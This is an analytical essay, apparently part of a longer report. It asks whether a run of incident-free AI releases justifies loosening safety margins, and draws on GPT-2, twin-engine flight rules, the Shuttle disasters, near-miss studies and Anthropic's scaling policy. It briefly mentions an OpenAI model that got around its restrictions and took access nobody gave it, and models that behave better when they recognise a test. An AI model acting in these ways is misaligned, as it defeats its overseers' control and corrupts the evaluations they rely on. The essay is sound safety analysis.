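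### Was the caution over GPT-2 a mistake?

OpenAI's statement gives GPT-2 as its example of the older approach, which treated a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. The company said it would not release the trained model because it feared malicious uses, and published a much smaller version instead. Some researchers approved, while others thought the danger was overblown or called the decision a publicity stunt.

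The small version of GPT-2 had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. Outside partners studied the models between releases. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that in a Cornell University test, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious. But it had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the model protected people less and less.

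The full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, followed in November. By then Cornell had given credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 to the May model, 6.72 to the August model and 6.91 to the full one. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* also reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledges that the company could not be aware of all threats. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

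Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in those decisions and objected to the 2025 account of them. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the release of GPT-2 was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and he said that none of its caution depended on expecting a sudden leap to AGI. He was more worried about the burden of proof the statement seemed to set, which would require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before people could act on a concern.

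The history mostly supports Brundage, though he was also defending his own work. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) presented the staged release as OpenAI's approach while it was still under way. However, MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI "revised its stance" in May 2019, when it moved from withholding the model to a staged release, which suggests the approach was not perfectly continuous. OpenAI also seems to have softened its 2025 statement after publishing it. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes a version that calls the caution "disproportionate" and says OpenAI "didn't release the model". The current version says it "initially" didn't.

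The harmless outcome doesn't show whether the caution was excessive, just as one safe dose doesn't prove Alexander's doctor wrong. OpenAI's actions in 2019 are a better guide to loosening margins than its later judgment of them. At each step, it compared the next model with one already public, and the absence of misuse was only one of its reasons for going ahead.

### Trust that systems earn in use

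In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly against special caution. They expect AI to spread slowly and under human control, as electricity and the internet did. Before an organisation let an AI system make consequential decisions, the system "would need to demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts". If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

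Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish uncertainty that more research can resolve from uncertainty that it probably can't. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more observations showed which. More research probably won't tell us whether a nuclear war will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same class as the asteroid, because the true risk may be zero and research could show that. They therefore prefer measures that help whether or not the risk is real, such as stronger cyber defences and better screening of the materials for biological weapons. Tight limits on models could backfire, since defenders would lose tools that determined attackers can build.

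In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* applied this view to proposals for restricting what companies may release. One of its objections, which Downes quotes, is that such measures respond to "anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones". A lab can accept this argument about government power and still keep a wide margin of its own, because waiting for realised harm would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

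Gradual adoption is a safeguard when a customer decides how much to trust a system. It helps much less against criminals, who can misuse a model without waiting for a hospital or bank to adopt it. It also doesn't cover a system that takes access nobody gave it, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it got around its restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of self-driving cars also favours safety margins. Each round of learning could be only somewhat larger than the last, so development took over two decades. Waymo, which expanded conservatively, did better than Cruise, which was more aggressive and lost its licence.

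### How many clean releases would be enough?

An invented example shows how a record could justify dropping a margin. A lab thinks there is a 20% chance that releases like its own are dangerous, with each carrying a 10% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance that they carry no risk. The risk of the first release is therefore 2%. If such releases are dangerous, the lab would get through ten without a catastrophe only 35% of the time. After ten clean releases, it should therefore lower the chance that they are dangerous to 8%, and the risk of the next release to about 0.8%.

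Suppose an extra margin, such as a slower roll-out, would halve the risk of a release, and a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as that margin. The margin is worth its cost if half the risk, times 1,000, is more than 1, which means a risk above 0.2%. After n clean releases, the risk of the next one without the margin is

0.1 × (0.2 × 0.9^n) / (0.2 × 0.9^n + 0.8)

This falls below 0.2% after 24 clean releases. From then on, the lab should drop the margin. Following the weak asymmetric rule, under which a quiet period alone never justifies loosening margins, would only waste the lab's money.

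The number of clean releases needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If a catastrophe were a million times as bad as keeping the margin, the lab would need 90. If dangerous releases also carried a risk of 1% each instead of 10%, it would need 710. The lab can build such a record only by taking the risk, and without the margin there is an 18% chance that the first 24 releases include a catastrophe. A lab that already has 24 clean releases has already taken this risk, but the risk makes releasing models a very bad way to find out whether they are dangerous.

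The count also restarts when a model brings a new kind of hazard. If the 25th model can design pathogens and none of the others could, the first 24 releases are no evidence of whether that ability is dangerous. If the lab again puts the chance at 20%, the risk is back to 2%, ten times the level at which the margin is worth keeping. The lab doesn't need to be sure that the hazard is new. A 10% chance of a new 2% risk is a 0.2% risk, which is enough to justify the margin however long the record from older models is. If models become dangerous at some unknown level of capability, each stronger model brings some chance of a new hazard.

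### What economists say about waiting and learning

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the same kind of learning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, which would happen at a random time and do more damage the more capable the technology had become. Some sectors would then be unable to switch back to the old one. People learn about the danger only as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

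Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster once it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In one illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Half the sectors using the new technology can't go back to the old one. With the old technology growing at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If no disaster has happened by then, the estimated chance that one is coming has fallen to about 3%.

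In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a clean record loosens safety margins, but only over decades. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, because it would do more damage and a short delay loses relatively little of its benefits, most of which lie far in the future. If the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt it sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse, and that early use might be worthwhile as an experiment if people learned from it.

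Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto starts from that last possibility. In Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, there are two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If adoption is reversible, society should adopt either fully or not at all, and it may adopt even if it expects to lose at first. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, a harm of 4. With nothing to learn, society should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If using AI reveals the truth and people can then stop, the limit rises to 40%, ignoring discounting. (The formula printed in the January 2024 draft gives a higher limit, because it has a minus sign where the proof implies a plus.)

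If adoption can't be reversed, someone who expects AI to be beneficial should adopt it more slowly than they otherwise would, while someone who expects it to be harmful may still want a little adoption to learn from. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm just as well, learning is no reason to speed up adoption.

Gans's point about exposure changes the 24-release example. If the lab kept its extra margin throughout, each dangerous release would have had only a 5% chance of catastrophe, so each clean release would be weaker evidence and the lab would need 49 of them. A cautious lab's record therefore shows less about what would happen without the caution, which is an argument for some less protected use. But Gans is mostly concerned with harms that people can notice and reduce, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. If the only way to discover a harm is to suffer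 a catastrophe, a lab shouldn't speed up to discover it sooner.

Conversely, a lab might argue that it should be careful now because researchers will soon understand the danger better. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a good that may cause damage later. They show that the prospect of better information justifies more prevention today only if people's *prudence* (the strength of their wish to save against uncertainty) is more than twice their *absolute risk aversion* (their dislike of a gamble of fixed size).

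In Jones's terms, where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the condition holds only if γ is below 1. At 1, the prospect of learning makes no difference. At 2, it is a reason for less prevention now, because people who can adjust later face less risk later and can consume more today. The value of keeping options open is a reason for more prevention, especially when nobody can undo today's choice. Gollier and Treich conclude that the general advice to stay flexible under uncertainty has a "weak economic basis". Their work fits a pollutant that builds up over time better than one disastrous release, but it does show that expecting to know more soon doesn't by itself determine how wide a margin should be.

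### How twin-engined airliners earned longer routes

Aviation regulators have relaxed one safety margin in careful stages. Before 1985, US rules kept twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, so that if one engine failed, the crew could land before the other did. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then extended the limit under a system called ETOPS. The dates below come from Chiles's *ETOPS Redefined* (2007), AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever*, and Defense Daily.

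| Year | Maximum time from an airport | Normal evidence of engine reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1985 | 60 minutes (75 in the Caribbean) | None specific to the route |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | 250,000 engine-hours; at most 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | A year at 120 minutes; at most 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours |
| 2000 | 207 minutes for some Boeing 777 flights | Selective approval |
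| 2007 | More than 180 minutes, with approval | Lower shutdown rates and more backup systems |

The engine-hours must come from the worldwide fleet of one combination of airframe and engine. FAA's *Appendix K* lets the agency accept fewer hours if there are compensating factors, such as experience on another aircraft, but a significant portion must still come from the aircraft in question. The shutdown rate is an average over the latest 12 months, so earlier good years don't offset a recent decline. FAA (2003) describes the year of reliable service at 120 minutes as the normal route to 180 minutes. Airlines whose engines later exceed set shutdown rates must review their operations for common causes.

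Rough arithmetic shows why this evidence was so useful. On an eight-hour flight by an aircraft that just meets the 120-minute standard, the chance that one of its two engines shuts down is about 1 in 1,250. The chance that the other then fails during a two-hour diversion is 1 in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both engines stop about once in 12.5 million flights. Airlines would need about 37 million flights without a double failure to show this directly. But 250,000 engine-hours, which is only about 15,600 flights, would include about a dozen single-engine shutdowns at the permitted rate, enough to measure the shutdown rate roughly.

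The same calculation for the 180-minute standard gives a double failure about once in 52 million flights. Regulators reduced one margin by allowing the extra hour, but the stricter limit on engine shutdowns more than makes up for it. Supporters cited in AOPA's *Turbine Pilot* argued that ETOPS flights were safer than flights on aircraft with three or four engines, partly because the rules also required more backup systems and special maintenance.

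The weak point is the assumption that engines fail independently. In August 2001 a single fuel leak stopped both engines of an Air Transat Airbus over the Atlantic, and the pilots had to glide to the Azores. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) accordingly covers fuel exhaustion, cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure as well as engine reliability.

The Boeing 777 got approval for longer routes before it had a service record. Boeing wanted approval for 180 minutes on the day it delivered the first 777, based on the combination of airframe and engine and on the plane's backup equipment. The FAA agreed, but Air & Space's *Old Faithful* reports that European regulators held their own airlines to 120 minutes for a year. Good engineering evidence can therefore replace part of a service record, though competent regulators may disagree about how much.

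### Would an AI release qualify?

ETOPS worked because airlines were asking to do more of something they already did. The hazard was still an engine failure far from land, and experience with one type of engine did not automatically count for another. AI labs are in this position when they adjust the protections on a model already in use, but usually not when they release a stronger one. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that the changes between OpenAI's systems would always be that small.

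Regulators could also count a failure that was much more common than the disaster they feared, which made a clean record much more informative. In the 24-release example, suppose each dangerous release had a 50% chance of producing either a catastrophe or a clear warning sign, and safe releases produced neither. Four releases without either would then justify dropping the margin. Candidate warning signs for AI labs include attempts by models to get around restrictions and harmful requests that get past filters. But nobody knows how many of these correspond to one catastrophe, whereas regulators could mostly calculate the risk of two engines failing from how often one fails. Labs can also miss warning signs during testing if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

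Airlines stood to save fuel and manufacturers to sell aircraft, but neither could approve their own extensions. A lab mostly judges its own evidence and has similar reasons to find it sufficient. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt a risky technology too early when they bear only part of the damage, and Gollier and Treich (2003) argue that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. As one remedy, Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting low-risk sectors use a new technology freely while keeping it out of the most dangerous ones until the estimated risk has fallen. A lab could likewise loosen its margins first for uses where a mistake would do limited harm, but an outsider should decide which uses those are.

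Each ETOPS extension was also easy to reverse. If an engine type began to fail more often, airlines could return to shorter routes, and even the worst accident would have destroyed only one aircraft. A lab can withdraw a model from its own online service, but it can't withdraw published weights such as GPT-2's or undo a catastrophe that happens before it withdraws a model.

OpenAI's handling of its long-running model in 2026 comes closest to meeting all these conditions. The company made the new monitor conservative at first, then tuned it to interrupt users less often, which it says did not weaken the protection. It already knew the model, could count the interruptions and the bad actions, and could pause access again at any time. But nobody outside the company had to approve the change.

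## How do organisations behave after long success and near misses?

Twin-engined airliners could fly longer routes only after their engines had met reliability standards that an outside regulator had set in advance. NASA, by contrast, both set the standards for the Space Shuttle and judged whether each flight met them. Over a run of successful flights, it relaxed some of those standards without deciding to accept more danger.

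### Challenger and Columbia

On 28 January 1986, after 24 Shuttle flights without the loss of a crew, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found a damaged O-ring as early as 1981. The design did not allow for any such damage, but NASA kept flying the Shuttle as it continued to return safely.

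In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The 24 earlier flights without a loss couldn't show who was right, because even at the engineers' figure there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

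The damaged seals were much better evidence than the safe landings. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman thought this reversed the meaning of a safety factor. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so officials could not know that it would stop at a third next time.

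Feynman found that the rules for the main engines had slipped in the same way. The original rule seems to have required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as NASA meant to use the engine. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA set their limit at 1,375 seconds, the time of the earliest known crack, which removed the twofold margin. Some then argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke right through, and by that definition no engine had failed. Yet the engineers were also learning and fixing faults while the standards fell. Of about 16 serious engine failures, 13 came in the first half of the total running time and three in the second.

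The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the forecast cold. But seals in the booster joints had been damaged on warm days too, and among the flights with damage there was no obvious link to temperature. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later examined all 23 earlier flights with data, including the undamaged ones. All four launches below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. The statisticians estimated that the chance of a catastrophic leak at 31°F, the temperature on launch day, was 13% or more. *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching note by Cherry, uses their article to warn students about judging a trend from only part of the data.

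The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how NASA came to accept the damage, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She described a *normalisation of deviance*, in which a group gradually comes to treat a departure from its own standards as normal. Engineers at NASA and its contractor would find unexpected damage, study it, conclude that it was tolerable and formally accept the risk. The next safe flight seemed to confirm their judgement, and everyone came to expect the damage. Vaughan thought that managers had mostly followed the rules, under pressure to keep to a schedule, and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* recalls that the agency had declared the Shuttle "fully operational" after only four launches. If Vaughan was right, more conscientious managers would not have been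 enough to prevent the accident.

After Challenger, NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the joint. It then flew 87 successful missions. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The Shuttle disintegrated on its way home, killing another seven people. NASA required that the tank shed nothing that could damage the Shuttle, but investigators found that foam had come off in more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Three months before Columbia's launch, a large piece from the same part of the tank had dented a booster. NASA had learned a great deal about O-rings from Challenger, but it came to accept foam loss much as it had accepted O-ring damage.

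### How success wears down a margin

In "Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks" (1988), the organisational researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken described three beliefs that people might hold about a run of successes. The first is that it doesn't change the odds of the next attempt succeeding, so someone who believed this would leave a safety margin unchanged. The second is that success makes people careless and the next success less likely, which would be a reason to tighten the margin. The third is that success proves people are competent and makes the next success more likely, which would be a reason to loosen it. Starbuck and Milliken thought that long success draws managers toward the third belief.

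Engineers usually start with a generous margin because they don't know exactly what a design will have to withstand. After enough successes, the margin begins to look like waste, so they remove a part, skip an inspection or run an engine harder. Each cut is small and usually harmless, and they use its success to justify the next one. But a success shows only that some margin was left, not how much, so the cuts continue until something breaks.

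Trimming safety margins after long success can be reasonable. Engineers do it to make things lighter and cheaper, and when something breaks, they learn where the limit was. But this is a bad way to find the limit if the break would be a catastrophe.

A clean record is weak evidence that a lab has kept its safety margin. In an invented example, a lab's first release carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, and after each success the lab trims its margin enough to raise the next release's risk by a fifth. It has an 89% chance of getting through 30 releases without a catastrophe. A lab that never trimmed would have a 99.7% chance, so the two labs would probably have the same record. But the first lab's 31st release would carry a risk of 2.4%, about 240 times that of its first. Over its first 40 releases, that lab would be more likely than not to have a catastrophe.

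The strong asymmetric rule needs an extra reason, and it has one if success usually makes organisations careless in this way, so it matters how common the effect is.

### Experiments on near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have run the main experiments on how people respond to near misses. In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), students, NASA employees and contractors judged a fictional manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission went well, in another the craft was lost, and in a third a design flaw caused trouble but the mission succeeded only by luck. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the loss.

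Psychologists call this *outcome bias*, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with medical decisions, but their first experiment had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated that experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. Students operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive or wait, with payoffs that depended on their choices. Everyone saw the same data on how storms could damage the wheels. According to the study's electronic supplement, one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. In a 2011 Harvard Business Review article, Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported results for a rover task of this kind. A severe storm was 95% likely and had a 40% chance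 of wrecking the wheels. About 75% of the people who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

Sensible learning could explain some of that gap. A rover facing three storms, each with a 40% chance of wrecking it, would survive all three only about one time in five, so a participant whose rover had survived them might reasonably suspect that 40% was too high. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but argued that near misses affect people mainly by making a risk feel smaller, rather than by leading them to calculate a lower probability.

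Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found a similar pattern with storms and floods in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, professional risk experts and members of the public both took fewer precautions after a near miss, so training in risk evidently didn't prevent the effect.

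However, the effect of a near miss depends on how people see it. According to *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), people who see a disaster that did not happen conclude that they are safe and take more risk, while people who see a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. A summary of the paper on PreventionWeb, a site about disaster risk, calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable", and adds that any near miss has "some plasticity in interpretation". Foam that falls off a tank and leaves a wing intact could fit either description.

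*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a later hurricane experiment, in which people who read about a harmless near miss again took fewer precautions than people who read about none. This drop disappeared when the near miss came with obvious damage. The harmless version made people more optimistic in general but didn't change their appetite for risk. If a lab's staff reacted to a harmless near miss in the same way, they would expect things to go well without feeling that they had become bolder.

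### Do other researchers find the same thing?

Research suggests that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. In workplace safety, AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* calls this research "unequivocal", but most of it comes from one small group of collaborators, and much of it asks people what they would do in an imagined situation.

Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022), in *The day after the disaster*, got a different result. They combined seven experiments in which 841 students played a computer game. Over 400 rounds, players chose houses in a safe village or in one of two risky villages that disasters sometimes struck, and earned a little money for their points. After a near miss, in which a disaster destroyed neighbouring houses but spared the player's own, players became more likely to move house, by 8 percentage points in one risky village and 14 in the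 other. The effect was small to moderate, about 0.3 standard deviations. A direct hit increased the likelihood of moving by 45 and 53 points.

The near misses here were of a different kind from those in the rover experiment, so this isn't a failed replication. Players could see their neighbours' blackened houses, and Tinsley and colleagues would expect such visible damage to alarm people. Moving also wasn't always a precaution. Every house in a village carried the same risk, and of the 474 players who moved after their first direct hit, 185 went to another house in the same village. Some players took three or more direct hits, so any of them who had moved to safety must have come back.

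Evidence from real storms is thinner. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 Florida residents in 2019 while the hurricane was heading for them. It missed, and months later 255 of them were less worried about flooding than they had been during the threat. This is hardly surprising and doesn't show that they were less worried than before the storm formed. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, whose work PreventionWeb cites, found no "cry wolf" effect in people who had received hurricane warnings that came to nothing.

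Near misses that leave no visible damage often seem to reassure people, though not all near misses do. Some of those that should worry an AI lab most would leave no visible damage, such as a model getting past a restriction and then doing nothing harmful with its access.

### What airlines and rocket makers learn from

Companies have procedures, records and regulators, so they may respond differently from students in a laboratory. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley tested this in "Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses" (2016), using data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They compared each airline with itself over time to see whether its accident rate improved after particular kinds of events. Airlines improved after accidents, both their own and other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger.

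The airlines' record is more reassuring than the Shuttle's. The airlines failed to learn from some of their near misses, but the study didn't find that near misses made them worse, and American flying became much safer over those decades. The airlines also worked under an outside regulator and had reporting systems that most industries lack.

Madsen and Vinit Desai reached a compatible result in a 2010 study of companies and agencies that launch rockets into orbit. These organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. Learning less from success is a milder problem than the decay that Starbuck and Milliken described.

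An organisation can learn only from near misses that its staff notice and report. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* surveyed 349 nurses. Only a third correctly recognised a near miss, and about half said they rarely or never reported one to the hospital's system. If a lab's staff behaved similarly, its count of near misses would be far too low, and that low count would look like a good safety record.

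### Bridges, and the trouble with choosing disasters

Bridge collapses provide evidence of a long cycle of success and failure. In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker compared the collapses of the Dee Bridge in England (1847), the Tay Bridge in Scotland (1879), the Quebec Bridge (1907) and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State (1940). They argued that in each case engineers had started with a cautious design and made it longer, lighter or more slender over many years, until an effect too small to matter in the early bridges became large enough to destroy a later one.

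At Tacoma Narrows that effect was the wind. The deck's girders were 8 feet deep for a main span of 2,800 feet, a ratio of 1 to 350. The Golden Gate Bridge, opened three years earlier, had a ratio of 1 to 168. Four months after the Tacoma Narrows bridge opened, its slender deck began to twist in a moderate wind and broke apart.

The collapses came about 30 years apart, roughly the time it takes one generation of engineers to replace another. The failures of several box-girder bridges around 1970 fit this pattern, and the engineer Henry Petroski later suggested that another failure was due around 2000. London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed, but it didn't collapse.

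This pattern rests on four collapses, or five with the failures around 1970. It also leaves out disasters that don't fit, such as the Ashtabula bridge in Ohio, which killed 92 people in 1876, and the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River, which killed 46 in 1967. The 30-year interval may well be a coincidence. The mechanism is more believable, because one can trace it through the designs, but these cases can't show how often it leads to collapse. Estimating that would require counting all the bridges that engineers made more slender and that are still standing.

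The same problem affects most famous examples of complacency. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen wrote in a 2011 article, quoted in the blog post *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019), that "Multiple near misses preceded (and foreshadowed) every disaster and business crisis we studied". But foam loss also preceded dozens of safe Shuttle landings. If near misses are common everywhere, investigators will find them before any disaster they examine.

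Imagine 1,000 companies with long clean records, 900 of which have trimmed their margins. Over the next decade, 2% of those 900 have a disaster, compared with 1% of the other 100, so 18 of the 19 disasters happen at companies that trimmed. Trimming doubled the risk, but 98% of the companies that trimmed had no disaster. Someone who studied only the 19 disasters would miss both facts and might conclude that trimming nearly always ends badly. Similarly, the danger of cold weather became clear only once statisticians included the undamaged flights.

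Challenger and Columbia therefore show convincingly how a capable organisation can persuade itself to give up a safety margin, but not how likely an AI lab is to do so. The airline and launch studies, which find a weaker effect, are better evidence of that likelihood because they include organisations that had no disaster.

### The opposite mistake

Learning from experience can also make people too cautious. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the *hot stove effect* in a 2001 paper, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones as well as hot ones.

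Denrell and March showed that learners who repeat what has worked tend to turn away from risky and unfamiliar options, even good ones, because they stop collecting evidence about the options they abandon. Suppose a company can choose a risky product that makes 30 or loses 10 with equal chances, or a safe one that always makes 5. The risky product makes 10 on average, twice as much as the safe one. The company tries the risky product and continues for as long as its average result is above 5. Half of all companies will lose 10 on the first try and give up, and by the third try 62.5% will have abandoned the better product without ever discovering their mistake. A company that was too optimistic at first would keep trying and learn that the risky product is better.

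Patience reduces the problem. If every company committed itself to ten tries before judging, only 17% would reject the better product.

Whether experience makes people too cautious or too bold depends largely on how often the bad outcome occurs. In the example, half of all tries go wrong, so many people have bad luck early. If the risky option instead caused ruin once in 100 tries, most people would try it 24 times without trouble and overrate it. Liang and colleagues cite research in which people who learn by repeated choice treat rare events as less likely than they are.

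One AI lab could easily make both mistakes and end up with its widest safety margins where the least is at stake. Embarrassing answers and petty misuse are common, so one bad week after a launch may lead a lab to keep heavy restrictions on a harmless feature. Catastrophes are rare or have never happened, so the same lab may trim the protections against them.

### What this means for a rule fixed in advance

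After a model has been out for six months without obvious harm, almost any ambiguous event will look harmless, so a lab should decide before the release which events will count as bad outcomes and what evidence would later justify a smaller margin.

A written rule isn't enough. NASA had written rules about its turbine blades, and got around them by changing what counted as a failure. It would be safer to have somebody who gains nothing from the release apply the definitions. This is particularly important for the weak asymmetric rule, because a lab that classes a near miss as a success will see no reason to respond. OpenAI missed warning signs in 2026 despite having reason to look for them. Alan MacCormack of Harvard Business School, drawing on NASA's missions to Mars, recommends reviewing every project, including the successful ones, to ask which mistakes could have made it fail.

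The hot stove effect is a problem for the weak rule. One piece of early bad luck could leave a useless restriction in place for years, because the restriction would prevent the lab from learning that it was useless. When the lab imposes a restriction, it should therefore set a date to review it and plan a way to test it. For example, it could lift a filter for a few hundred vetted users and measure what happens. Lifting protections against catastrophe would be a bad way to test them, so for those the lab would have to rely on deliberate attacks in controlled conditions.

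The strong rule, tightening after each success, could make up for carelessness that nobody can see. If a lab's risk grew by a fifth with every release, as in the example, cutting it by a sixth each time would cancel the drift exactly. But the fifth was an invented figure, and the airline study gives no sign of a steady decline that a rule could match. A lab can instead look for drift directly by tracking how many checks it has waived, how often it has redefined a threshold and how much testing time it has cut since the last release. It should tighten if those numbers are getting worse, but it has no such reason if they are steady, however long its clean record.

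## How have the labs' written safety policies changed since 2023?

Outsiders can check for some of this drift by comparing successive versions of the frontier safety frameworks that the labs publish. Anthropic has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), more often than any other lab, issuing nine versions since September 2023. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current.

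### The 2023 promise to pause

Anthropic modelled its first RSP loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The policy described a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter protections than the last. Anthropic (2023) placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A later model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

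Anthropic's central promise was to stop making models more capable, or to delay releasing them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the protections for their level. It would pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the security around its weights. It would not release an ASL-3 model until thorough red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful results out of a model, had found no risk of catastrophe. It also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, so that it could always recognize the next danger level before reaching it.

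Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its RSP in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and that the second extended this exception to some cases where a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent protections.

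### Small changes in versions 2.0 to 2.2

In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, Anthropic loosened many details and added some requirements. Early signs of self-replication no longer triggered ASL-3 protections, only further tests and faster preparation. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company had chosen the original trigger so that it would have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. By 2024 it believed that abilities at that level "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard".

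Anthropic also dropped the sixfold scaling buffer. Anthropic said the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It replaced a detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards with a description of what they had to achieve. It tightened other parts of the policy by adding a threshold for AI that could significantly speed up AI development and by requiring written reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards.

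The new version also extended the longest interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some of them had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. One lesson it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility. This is a small example of relaxing a standard after missing it, though Anthropic had a sensible reason, because the short interval had pushed its teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests.

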